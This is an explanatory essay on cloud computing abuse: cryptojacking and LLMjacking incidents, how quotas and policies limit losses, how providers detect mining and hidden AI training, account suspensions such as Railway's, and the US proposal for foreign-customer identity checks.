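The US Agency for International Development ran up nearly $500,000 in Azure charges after intruders guessed the password of an administrator account in a test environment, according to SC Media's *USAID subjected to cryptojacking, documents reveal*. The intruders used that account to create another, from which they mined cryptocurrency. Microsoft worked out how they had got in, so detection rather than a quota probably ended the theft. An organisation that uses a test environment for small experiments has little need for half a million dollars' worth of machines there, so a low quota would hardly have hindered its work.

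Cloud providers can stop an intruder's spending quickly once they detect it, but the victim may lose access too. In June 2025, Benito Bejarano reported in *Security breach in Azure suscription, account disabled* that Azure had detected an intruder's new machines and disabled every subscription involved. The customer then couldn't open a support request, because that required an active subscription.

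### A script that asked for up to 999 machines

An intruder who checks the victim's quota before launching anything can avoid those failed launches. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, in which intruders had stolen credentials with nearly full administrative rights in a number of customers' accounts. They looked up each account's quotas, then sent trial requests that tested their permissions without starting a machine. Their miners were running within 10 minutes of the first login.

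The intruders set up 14 auto scaling groups, which are sets of machines that AWS starts and stops automatically to match a target number. Each group had an initial target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999, so the initial target across all groups was 280 machines and the maximum was 13,986.

No ordinary customer has a quota for anywhere near that many machines. The only machine type in AWS's example of the intruders' settings uses 16 vCPUs, so 280 machines would need 4,480 vCPUs and the maximum would need about 224,000. A victim with a quota of 640 vCPUs would have got 40 machines, and a new customer with AWS's default of 5 would have got none. The intruders presumably chose 999 to get as many machines as the quota allowed.

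When the groups could grow no further, the intruders launched more machines directly to use up the remaining quota. AWS keeps separate quotas for ordinary machines and for its cheaper, interruptible Spot machines, and the intruders used both. They looked for GPU machines only among the Spot ones and filled the ordinary quota with machines that had no GPUs. They also ran miners on AWS's container service, sometimes creating more than 50 clusters in a single attack.

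Each victim's bill therefore depended on its quota, which determined how many machines it paid for, and on how quickly the intrusion was detected. The intruders tried to delay the clean-up by switching on a setting that protects machines from deletion. AWS says that GuardDuty, which it sells, identified the campaign and quickly alerted customers. But AWS published neither the victims' losses nor how long the miners ran, so it is hard to tell how much the alerts saved.

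The campaign is the best evidence that quota matters to intruders, because the attackers checked it first. An intruder who finds a GPU quota of zero may move on to another stolen account.

### Five failed launches of an H100 machine

Another intruder ran into a limit that was not set for security. On 28 November 2025, the intruder found working credentials for an AWS account in storage that the owner had left open to the public. Brucato and Clark, who work for the security company Sysdig, report that the intruder gained administrative rights within eight minutes, first used the victim's access to run several AI models, and then turned to GPUs.

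The intruder tried five times to start a machine with eight H100s, but AWS had none available. The next attempt, for a machine with eight A100s, succeeded. Brucato and Clark could not establish why the intruder shut it down after five minutes. At $32.77 an hour, those five minutes would have cost the victim $2.73, and a month would have cost about $23,600.

Quota did very little to limit this intrusion. Starting the A100 machine required a P quota of at least 96 vCPUs, and the victim probably had at least 192, since AWS attributed the failed H100 launches to capacity rather than quota. The victim may have requested that quota for its own work or kept an older, larger default.

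The H100 launches failed because no H100s were available, and the A100 launch ended because the intruder chose to stop it. Neither is a safeguard anyone could rely on, because H100s might have been available an hour later or in another region, and a different intruder might have left the A100s running.

It is unclear what the intruder wanted the machine for. The intruder had a script that would have installed software for training an AI model, but it tried to download training code from an address that did not exist, so Brucato and Clark suspected that a language model had written the script. They thought the intruder might have wanted to train a model or resell the machine. Any training would have been modest in scale, since the A100 machine would have needed more than 300 years at 40 percent of its peak to reach the European Union's threshold.

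### An intruder who asked support for more

An intruder who wants more than the victim's quota can ask the provider to raise it, as an honest customer would. Wiz's *Cryptojacking via Azure Batch* (2024) describes a February 2024 case in which someone took over an Azure administrator's account that had no multi-factor authentication, so a password alone was enough to log in. The intruder created accounts with Azure Batch, a service for running large jobs on pools of machines, and asked Microsoft's support staff to raise the accounts' quotas. The intruder then deployed pools that mined cryptocurrency.

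It is not clear whether Microsoft approved the request. A summary of the security blog dfir.ch's investigation on the developer news site daily.dev mentions the request and the pools but not Microsoft's answer. There is some reason to think the answer was yes. NetSPI's *Extracting Sensitive Information from the Azure Batch Service* reports that its testers had to request more pool quota before they could use Azure Batch at all. If the victim also started with no quota, the pools could not have run until Microsoft approved some. But the victim may already have had some. The summaries also omit the size of the bill and what ended the mining, so the case can't be counted as a success or a failure for quota review.

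It does show why an intruder might risk contact with support staff. *Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure*, an entry in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, gives another reason: using up a victim's entire quota may raise suspicion. The victim's own staff would no longer be able to start machines. Extra quota lets the intruder mine without getting in their way.

A reviewer's usual questions are of limited use here, because the company exists, has a payment record and may have its use case on file. The reviewer needs to know whether the person asking works there. A provider could find out by notifying a second contact at the company before raising a quota, much as a phone call to Riot Games might have exposed Ho. This would slow legitimate requests a little, and it would fail if the intruder had already changed the contact details.

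### Stolen access to AI models

GPU quotas matter less to an intruder who can use the victim's access to AI models. In LLMjacking, someone uses stolen credentials to run language models at the account holder's expense. The provider already runs the models on its GPUs, so the intruder doesn't need to find a free machine or set one up. Sysdig first described the practice in May 2024, and an early estimate was that it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day (TechRadar, *LLM services are being hit by hackers*).

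The bills have grown since then. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, draws on incidents that Mandiant investigated this year in finance, retail, technology and transport. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the intruder. Google selected these large cases. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, notes that the company gave no number of victims and no total loss, so the figures can't be used to estimate what a typical victim pays.

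An intruder would need 127 of AWS's A100 machines to spend $100,000 in a day, which would require a P quota of about 12,200 vCPUs. Very few companies have a quota that large. Model services have separate quotas, which usually limit how many requests or how much text an account can process per minute. These were evidently high enough for some intruders to spend that much in a day without renting any GPU machines.

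The victim may not have used AI before. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes several incidents in which intruders switched on model services that the victim had never activated. A company that has never asked for GPUs is usually protected by a default GPU quota of zero. These companies had no such protection, or the intruders removed it.

In the most detailed case, reported in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026), an intruder made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. If those calls account for the whole sum, they cost about $2 each and the victim was losing at least $120,000 an hour. But Google's more cautious figure is over $100,000 a day, so some of the charges may have built up outside those eight hours.

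The intruder was supplying a service called Jet Night, which sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Google concluded that Jet Night could make a profit only by using stolen keys. Resellers like this one sell a victim's quota to their own customers, and Markovic describes another that drained a company's quotas this way. Draining a quota can also lock the victim out of the models it is paying for.

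Limits on model use did hinder some intruders. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one who kept creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud to get around rate limits, while watching the billing page to see how much the victim was being charged. A limit on each account is weak if an intruder can make new accounts for free, a problem GitHub also had with PurpleUrchin. A limit on the whole organisation's spending would apply however many accounts the intruder made.

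Duggan also describes attackers who linked their own cloud projects to victims' billing accounts and ran a model on the victims' money. These attackers use the victims' credit rather than their quota, so cutting the quotas on the victims' own projects would not help.

As far as the accounts show, these thefts ended when the victim discovered the intrusion and revoked the stolen key. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, and Google thought revoked keys were the likely cause. The service evidently came back each time, which suggests it had other keys.

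Stolen access can also harm people other than the account holder. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, warned that criminals could use stolen model access to launch large numbers of cheap automated attacks. They might pay for that computing if they had to, but stealing it is cheaper and leaves the account in the victim's name.

### Limits that customers set for themselves

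Customers can limit how much an intruder could steal through their accounts, and they have good reason to, since they are likely to receive the bill. Microsoft advises them to limit unused quota. A company that has 192 vCPUs of P quota in each of ten regions but works in only one could remove its quota in the other nine. This would cut its maximum daily loss on A100 machines from $15,730 to $1,573 without taking away any quota it currently uses.

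The drawback is that the company may need the quota later. A startup that spent weeks getting its GPU quota approved will be reluctant to give any of it back. If it also requested GPUs early, as the venture studio author recommends, it may have unused quota in accounts that nobody is watching closely. Strict reviews may therefore increase the quota available to intruders, although no published case shows that a victim had spare quota for this reason. Providers could reduce the problem by promising to restore quota quickly to customers who give it up voluntarily.

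Alerts on quota increases take less work. Microsoft's incident responders treat an unexpected increase as one of the first signs of stolen computing, particularly if several happen within a short time or if the increase is for a region or GPU type the organisation rarely uses. A company that asks for more quota twice a year could easily explain nearly every false alarm. The alerts would have been most useful in the cases where intruders waited up to a month after the increase before mining.

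It would not have helped in the campaign AWS described if, as AWS's account suggests, the intruders used only the quota they found. The miners were running in 10 minutes, so an alert about the machines themselves would also have come too late to prevent the theft, though it could still have shortened it. Some intruders on Azure avoid the victim's alerts altogether by transferring a subscription to an organisation they control, where the victim's security staff can no longer see everything that happens.

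A policy that forbids GPU machines is stronger than an alert because an alert works only if someone reads it. Brucato and Clark recommend service control policies, rules that a company sets once for all its AWS accounts and that apply whatever permissions a user has within an account. One rule can block every machine type the company hasn't approved, and another can block AI models it doesn't use.

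The first rule would probably have stopped both the H100 and the A100 launches in the intrusion they investigated. The intruder became an administrator of the hijacked account, but tried and failed to take over a role in the organisation's main account, where such rules are set. A GPU quota of zero would also have stopped the launches, but an administrator could have asked AWS to raise it.

These policies fail if the intruder controls the level at which the company sets them. Some intruders Microsoft investigated had compromised a global administrator account, and the MITRE ATT&CK entry warns that intruders may change organisation-wide rules on machine size. A ban on GPU machines also doesn't stop intruders from mining on ordinary processors or using any AI models the company hasn't blocked separately.

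For model access, Google recommends spending caps and a quota for each model. A cap that stops all requests can interrupt a company's own products on a busy day, so many customers will prefer an alert, which only warns them. But billing data can lag behind usage, and if intruders are spending $100,000 a day, a six-hour delay costs $25,000. Intruders who test stolen keys with tiny requests also stay below the alert threshold until they are ready to start spending.

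These controls don't replace a secure login. Nearly all the compromised accounts in Microsoft's investigations lacked multi-factor authentication, and the intruder Sysdig followed had found publicly accessible credentials. Quota limits matter once an intruder has logged in, and they protect some customers far better than others. A law firm can ban GPU machines outright without disrupting its work. An AI developer that trains models every day can only restrict them to the types and regions it uses, so an intruder can still use whatever part of that quota is idle.

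## How providers detect and shut down forbidden workloads

Quotas and company-wide policies restrict what someone can start. Once a machine is running, the provider has to recognise forbidden work and decide whether to warn the customer or shut the work down. Providers generally promise, as AWS does, not to access customers' code and data except in limited circumstances, so they rely mostly on indirect evidence.

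### What a provider can see from outside

Heim and colleagues sorted this evidence using providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. The table simplifies their findings.

| Type of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Type of machine, hours rented | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, to monitor the service | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
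| Machine measurements | How busy the GPU's cores and memory are | Some do | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents | Code, training data, model settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the hardest evidence for a customer to disguise because the provider creates them. A customer that rents eight H100s for a week can lie about the purpose but can't hide the rental. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves their networks. Even when traffic is encrypted, they can see which addresses a machine contacts, how much data it sends and when.

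### Why mining is easy to recognise

Most cryptocurrency miners join a pool, a group that shares the work and the coins, so their machines keep contacting a limited number of known addresses. Miners also tend to use one of a few widely available programs. Mining keeps a processor about equally busy day and night, whereas the load on a shopping website rises and falls with its visitors.

Google Cloud's Virtual Machine Threat Detection service scans the memory of virtual machines for cryptocurrency-mining programs. It works from the hypervisor, the software that creates and runs virtual machines on a physical computer. It scans each machine just after the machine is created and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing it. The service compares fingerprints of the memory with those of known mining programs, and searches for patterns such as the fixed numbers that mining calculations use.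 The pattern search can catch a program that someone has altered enough to change its fingerprint. If either method finds a match, the service tries to identify the program responsible and reports a high-severity threat to the customer.

An intruder who controls the virtual machine can't easily switch the scanner off, because it runs outside the machine. The intruder may still have almost half an hour of computing time between scans. At AWS's price for an eight-GPU A100 machine, that time would cost the victim about $16, or about $3,300 for 200 machines.

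The scanner can't read Confidential VMs, which are virtual machines with encrypted memory. It also doesn't support machines with Arm processors, and it detects few miners written for Windows.

A larger limitation is that the service is a security product for customers. It is well suited to warning the victim of a hijacking, but a customer who mines deliberately would receive a warning about their own miner, so Google would need other methods to catch them. The Record's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability* reports that the service was off by default when it launched in 2022, to avoid false alarms. Google now turns it on automatically for customers on a premium security plan, who can turn it off.

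Miners can look less suspicious by relaying their traffic through a private server, rewriting their software or running it more slowly. Slower mining earns fewer coins per machine, and a low quota makes it harder to make up the loss by adding machines.

### Recognising AI training

Providers can detect cryptocurrency mining by looking for known mining programs, because few customers have a legitimate reason to run one on a rented machine. AI training is usually legitimate, and customers who break the rules use the same free software for it as those who don't. A provider that found this software in a machine's memory would learn almost nothing about whether the customer was breaking a rule.

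Heim and colleagues proposed workload classification, in which a provider works out what type of computing a customer is doing, mainly whether they are training a model or running a trained one (inference). The provider would first list the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It would verify the identity of anyone who wanted that hardware and ask what they planned to do with it. Software would then compare the customer's answer with measurements from the machines, and the provider would investigate further if the result was unclear.

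Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to involve tens of thousands of AI chips that stayed busy fairly constantly, exchanged data in regular patterns and had little contact with the outside internet. The best evidence at the time came from classifiers that other researchers had trained on an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 workloads, which could tell apart ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers had mostly generated their test data themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if false alarms went to a regulator.

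Three teams tested more direct methods in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) came closest to a cloud provider's situation in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they read nine measurements built into Nvidia's GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use. Their data came from 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work such as mining, on nine GPU models.

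*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of an H200, recording for five seconds at a time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm the meter can detect.

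| Test | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2 percent accuracy | 43 to 87 percent of training detected | Needs measurements that the customer can't falsify |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97 percent accuracy | 48 to 88 percent detected, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule | One GPU |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96 percent of training detected, with 1 percent false alarms | At least 87 percent of runs detected over a day | Simulated data |

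In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test of the disguises in the table's third column, the evaders could study an earlier version of the classifier to look for weaknesses. The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of training that was spread over several GPUs, as any large run would be, even when the disguise was new to it.

Training is hard to hide because it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. After each pass through the model, training also has to calculate how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computation as the pass. An evader can spread this work out or mix it with inference, but both slow the training down. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. The best disguise against the data-centre meter varied the amount of work in each cycle. It didn't slow the machines, but in small-scale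 tests training needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

The meter would be less useful for monitoring ordinary cloud customers. In the simulation, one workload accounted for 90 percent of the data centre's AI power at its peak, so a customer renting a few dozen GPUs in a shared building would probably not stand out. Other workloads with a similar rhythm of power use can also trigger the detector.

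False alarms are a bigger obstacle for a cloud provider than they appear from these accuracy figures. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9 percent of training and mislabelled 3.06 percent of other work as training. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 workloads that customers say are not training, and 50 of them secretly are. If the same rates applied to whole workloads, the classifier would flag about 49 of the 50, along with about 304 workloads that customers had described truthfully. Only about 14 percent of the flagged workloads would be training.

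A provider that requires stronger evidence before flagging a customer will miss more hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud providers to prefer the stricter requirement, to avoid flagging legitimate customers, while a regulator searching for covert training would accept more false alarms. A commercial provider might therefore detect less training than a regulator using the same classifier.

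### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating how much computation a customer has done, whatever it was for. Its simplest form needs only billing records. If a customer rents *n* GPUs for *t* seconds, each can perform at most *s* operations a second, and the customer uses a fraction *u* of that speed, the total is *n* × *s* × *u* × *t* operations.

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, for 30 days. Even at full speed, the chips could perform only about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the European Union's threshold. The provider can conclude, without measuring anything inside the machines, that the customer did not pass the threshold on them that month.

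The estimate is an upper limit because the customer may have left some GPUs idle or run several unrelated jobs. A provider can refine it by measuring how busy the chips were or how much data moved through their memory. Power use also helps, but it isn't proportional to the work done.

A customer could also stay under a limit by splitting a training run between providers. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the rate of computation as well as the total. A run using 1,000 H100s at full speed would reach 10^25 operations in about 116 days, even if the customer switched providers every month. Somebody would still have to combine the providers' records, which contain commercially sensitive information.

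### Recognising a forbidden use of AI

Classifying a workload can show that a customer is training a model, but not what the model is for. Someone adapting an image model to medical scans and someone adapting one to make fake pornography of a colleague could rent the same GPU, run the same software and use about the same amount of power. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could not verify details such as the training data without seeing the customer's code or data.

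Confidential computing, which protects code and data while a machine is using them, might eventually let customers prove selected facts about their work without revealing the rest. But the same kind of protection prevents Google's scanner from looking for cryptocurrency miners in Confidential VMs. A provider that offers it would be relying on customers to prove that they were following the rules, and those breaking them would have no reason to cooperate.

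### Google Colab's restrictions on AI work

Google Colab lets people write and run code in a browser, with some free access to GPUs. Unlike most providers, it bans particular kinds of AI work by name.

In April 2024, Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Colab contained two lists of forbidden activities. The first applied to everyone using machines that Colab manages, including paying customers, and banned activities such as cryptocurrency mining, password cracking, denial-of-service attacks, creating deepfakes, and using several accounts to get around limits. The second applied only to free users and included training chess programs, controlling the machine remotely, and contributing to distributed computing projects.

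The chess rule shows that a ban on AI training can be unrelated to safety. Google wants to reserve its free machines for students and others who are actively programming, and a chess program can train for hours unattended. Unlike the chess rule, the deepfake rule also applies to paying users.

Google added deepfakes to Colab's list of banned uses between 14 and 24 May 2022 without announcing the change, according to Business Insider's *Google bans deepfakes on its machine-learning research product Colab* (2022). A spokesperson later told TechCrunch that Google had reviewed how people could abuse Colab. The Decoder's *Google Colab bans deepfake training* said the ban applied to the free version, so Google may have extended it to paid users later, or the report may have been imprecise. The developer of DeepFaceLab, a popular deepfake program, doubted that Google's motive was ethical.

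Google warned Colab users who ran DeepFaceLab that they might be running forbidden code and could lose access. But FaceSwap, another deepfake program, still ran without a warning, according to eMarketer's *Google takes a stand on deepfake AI, bans training models in lab*. This suggests that Google was detecting a particular program rather than deepfake training in general. If so, users could easily evade the ban by switching to different software.

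Colab's terms of service, which Google (2024) last modified in May 2024, require users to accept the restrictions in the FAQ. In October 2026, Google still had separate rules for free and paying users and refused to explain how it detected abuse, because abusers would exploit the information. It could at any time, without warning, end a free session that broke the rules, but acknowledged that it didn't end all of them.

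The secrecy makes it hard for users to know what they did wrong. In October 2025, Colab disconnected someone who used it to copy files between cloud storage services twice in one day, for running code that was "disallowed in our free of charge tier". The disconnection message pointed to the FAQ and offered a way to report a mistake, but did not specify which rule the user had broken. The user had done the same thing before without trouble and asked in a forum thread, *Google Colab*, whether Google had started cracking down on it.

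### The suspension of Railway

Losing the account a business runs on does far more harm than losing a free Colab session. Railway hosts software for about 3 million users on Google Cloud, AWS and its own machines. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's main account. Sharwood (2026) reported in *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* that Railway said it was spending more than $10 million with Google.

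Railway engineers Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) wrote in *Incident Report* that monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC and that staff identified the suspension as the cause at 22:19. They put the suspension at 22:20, so at least one of the times must be slightly wrong. Railway filed an urgent support ticket at 22:22 and contacted its account manager at Google. Google restored access to the account at 22:29.

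Google suspended Railway's account for less than 20 minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Lifting the suspension did not restart Railway's machines on Google Cloud or reconnect their disks and networks, which had to be recovered separately. Railway's software on AWS and its own machines kept running, but the system that directed visitors to it depended on Google Cloud. When the cached routes expired at 22:35, visitors could no longer reach it. Railway's customers also couldn't access their database backups, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

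Railway says Google suspended its account by mistake, without advance notice, in an automated action that affected many accounts. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ reported on it. Google quickly restored access, which supports Railway's explanation but doesn't prove it, since a provider might also restore an important customer's access while it investigates a real problem. For example, one of Railway's 3 million users could have done something forbidden, but nobody has published evidence of that.

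It is also unclear what Google's software was looking for. The case shows the harm a wrongful suspension can do, but it is not evidence that mining detectors or AI classifiers are unreliable. Google has not said how many accounts it suspended that day or how many it restored, so we can't tell from this case how often it makes such mistakes.

Railway accepted responsibility for letting one supplier's decision take down its whole service. It planned to spread its databases across AWS and its own machines, stop relying on Google Cloud to direct traffic, and keep Google only as a backup. At least one of its customers moved to Azure. Neither Railway's report nor InfoQ's mentions any change to Google's suspension process.

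### Immediate suspension or notice first

Immediate, automatic suspension is easiest to justify when losses are growing fast. The company whose AI access Jet Night resold may have been losing $120,000 an hour, and at that rate a day's notice before suspension would have cost $2.9 million. Notice also gives a criminal time to copy data, delete evidence or move to another account, and lets an attack on other people continue. Ho, for example, kept his machines running after a failed payment by persuading AWS to wait.

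Giving notice before suspending an account makes more sense when the possible loss is small and the customer depends heavily on the account. Suppose a detector flags a customer for abusing one A100 machine, at $32.77 an hour, and the flag has a 90 percent chance of being right. Waiting a day would cost $786 if the flag is right, so the expected loss from waiting is about $710. If the flag is wrong, an immediate suspension harms an honest customer. Waiting is better on average if that harm would exceed about $7,000, as it easily could for a company whose website runs on the same account.

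With the same 90 percent confidence but losses of $120,000 an hour, waiting a day would be justified only if shutting down an honest customer would do more than about $26 million in harm.

A provider has a financial reason to suspend accounts too readily, because it may bear the loss from fraud while the customer bears most of the harm from a mistaken suspension. It has much more reason to be careful with a $10 million customer, whose loss would also hurt the provider, than with a small company that spends $200 a month.

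A provider can suspend only part of an account. It could block new machines but leave existing ones running, as AWS could have done with Ho. It could also shut down the GPUs but not the website, or let a suspended customer download its data. These measures would have limited the harm to Railway and its users, though some would be unsafe if an intruder controlled the account.

Giving reasons is harder, because abusers can use a detailed explanation to avoid detection. But a provider could tell the customer whether the problem was an unpaid bill, a suspected intruder, mining or a legal restriction, without revealing which signal it relied on. The Colab user could then have learned whether file copying was forbidden, and a company wrongly accused of mining would know what it had to disprove.

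A suspended customer may be unable to appeal. Bejarano, the Azure customer locked out after an intrusion, could not open a support request, while Railway, which had an account manager, got its access back seven minutes after filing a ticket. A provider could fix this cheaply by accepting appeals from suspended accounts and having a person review them within a fixed time. Without such a channel, a small customer is more likely than a large one to stay cut off after the same mistake.

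## The US proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

Suspending an account does little to stop someone who can open another under a different name, as Parks did. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. It would let some providers use their abuse controls instead. The rule does not appear to have taken effect, so US providers still mostly set their own policies on identity checks.

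### Two executive orders

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed the rule. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, carry out an attack and move to new servers before investigators can identify them. Foreign resellers make this identification harder because they may not record who their customers are.

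On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers and allowed it to restrict some customers' access. The department asked for public comments that September and received 21. In October 2023, Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI added duties concerning foreign resellers and the training of large AI models. The department combined the requirements of both orders in one proposal and accepted comments until 29 April 2024.

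### Checking who a customer is

Each US provider would need a written customer identification program. The provider would first have to establish whether a customer and its beneficial owners were US persons, which include citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone located in the United States. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account.

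Before opening an account for anyone else, the provider would collect a name, address, email address and phone number, the means and source of payment, and the names of any beneficial owners. It would also record the IP addresses the customer used to access the account, with dates and times. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

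The provider would then check these details, using documents or other methods, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its program would specify when to refuse an account, what customers could do while they waited for verification, and how to help legitimate customers who failed it. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used the account. It would send the department a certification every year and keep count of the customers it could not verify.

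A provider that broke the rule could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could lead to a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

None of these duties depends on how much computing a customer uses. They would cover free trials, and a foreign student who rented one GPU for an hour would need to pass an identity check. A provider could still ask for stronger evidence from customers it considered riskier.

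These checks would probably have missed several of the frauds and thefts described earlier. Parks was an American with American companies, so the verification duty would not have covered him. Ho was a foreigner who claimed to be an American. AWS would have had to do "reasonable due diligence" on that claim, but his documents had already satisfied AWS's existing checks. An intruder in a hijacked account would be using an account already verified in the victim's name.

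The rule would be more useful against foreign customers who pay their bills and use their real names. If one of them used rented machines to attack someone, investigators could get the customer's identity from the provider.

### Resellers, AI training and bans

American resellers would count as providers, though they could adopt the program of the company that supplied them. Foreign resellers would need their own programs. A US provider would have to give the department a copy of a foreign reseller's program within ten days of a request. It would also have to drop a reseller within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed a failure.

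A foreign subsidiary of an American provider would not count as a US provider. Commenters had argued that including subsidiaries would exceed the 2021 order. A subsidiary that resold access to its parent's machines might still count as a foreign reseller, so the exclusion may be narrower than it looks.

Providers would also have to report certain AI training by foreigners to the government, though reporting would not stop the training. The duty would apply when a provider knew that a transaction could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" would include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. The provider would have 15 days to file a report listing the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the planned dates, the type of AI chip and the measures protecting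 the finished model from theft.

The draft has no numerical threshold for these reports. The department planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as AI changed. Until then, Executive Order 14110 provided a test with two main conditions: the training had to use more than 10^26 operations and take place on connected machines in a single data centre with a combined peak of at least 10^20 operations a second.

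Finally, the department could ban or restrict accounts through "special measures". It could target a foreign person who repeatedly used American cloud services for cyberattacks or supplied them to attackers. It could also target customers in a country where a significant number of people did so. A measure would last up to a year unless the department extended it. Providers would have at least 180 days before they had to act, which would give a hacker plenty of time to move, so these measures seem better suited to established resellers.

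### After the revocation of Executive Order 14110

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security has described the 2021 order as the basis for the proposal's know-your-customer requirements and Biden's as the basis for its records on foreign AI training. The revocation therefore affected the recordkeeping provisions more than the know-your-customer requirements.

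| Part of the proposal | Order that called for it | Effect of the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying foreign customers | 13984 (2021) | None |
| Bans and restrictions on access | 13984 (2021) | None |
| Making foreign resellers identify customers | 14110 (2023) | The explicit instruction is gone |
| Reporting foreign training of large AI models | 14110 (2023) | The explicit instruction is gone |

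The draft's list of legal authorities cites the 2021 order and not Biden's, so the revocation formally left that list intact. But the 2021 order concerns the identity and conduct of foreign cloud customers, so it is a weak basis for requiring AI training reports. It is a better basis for the reseller duties because it mentions people who sublease cloud services. The department could still finalise the identity checks on their own.

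The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026. The law firm Akin Gump predicted in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* that a final rule would follow the comment period. However, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. Even after a final rule, the department expected to give providers up to a year to comply.

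The department has since turned to export controls. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and some other places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Data centres may therefore have to investigate some customers, but that is not a general duty to identify everyone who opens an account.

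### Abuse controls in place of identification

Under the 2024 draft, a provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks by setting up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". The provider would watch for signs of possible cyberattacks, such as suspicious identity details, unusual account activity, and warnings from victims or the police. It would respond with measures such as contacting the customer, monitoring the account, closing it or accepting only trusted payment methods.

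Much of this resembles the fraud scoring and suspension that providers already use, but approval for the exemption would not be automatic. The commerce secretary would consult the secretaries of defence and homeland security, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. They would consider how well the provider detected abuse and supervised its resellers, whether it voluntarily helped investigators, and whether it had joined an industry group that shared warning signs while protecting customers' privacy. A provider would have to update the Commerce Department every year, and the department could withdraw the exemption at any time.

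Most fraud systems would need changes to qualify. A customer who pays for servers and uses them to attack hospitals could still have an excellent payment fraud score. The provider would need some other sign of the attack, such as unusual network traffic or a complaint from a hospital.

A provider with good detection might stop a customer who was running an attack sooner than a provider that had only copied the customer's passport. But if the customer got away, the first provider might have only an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet to give investigators. Abuse controls can therefore replace identification fairly well for ending an attack, but less well for finding out who was responsible.

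Exempt providers would still have to report when foreign customers train large AI models, and to identify those customers by name, address and beneficial owners. If the department now dropped this reporting requirement but kept the exemption, the rule would not require exempt providers to identify anyone.

### Egan and Heim's threshold

AI policy researchers Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in the same month as Biden's order. The US government would set a compute threshold that covered frontier AI development but not other developers, and would adjust it over time. Cloud providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim based the scheme on know-your-customer checks in banking, which are meant to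 prevent crimes such as money laundering.

Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to give the government early warning of sudden advances in AI and help it build the expertise needed to regulate them. They also wanted to close the gap that let companies rent chips that export controls barred them from buying. They argued that cloud access allows more precise control than chip sales do, because a government can't easily take back a chip after its sale, whereas a provider can limit how much computing a customer rents and cut off access at any time.

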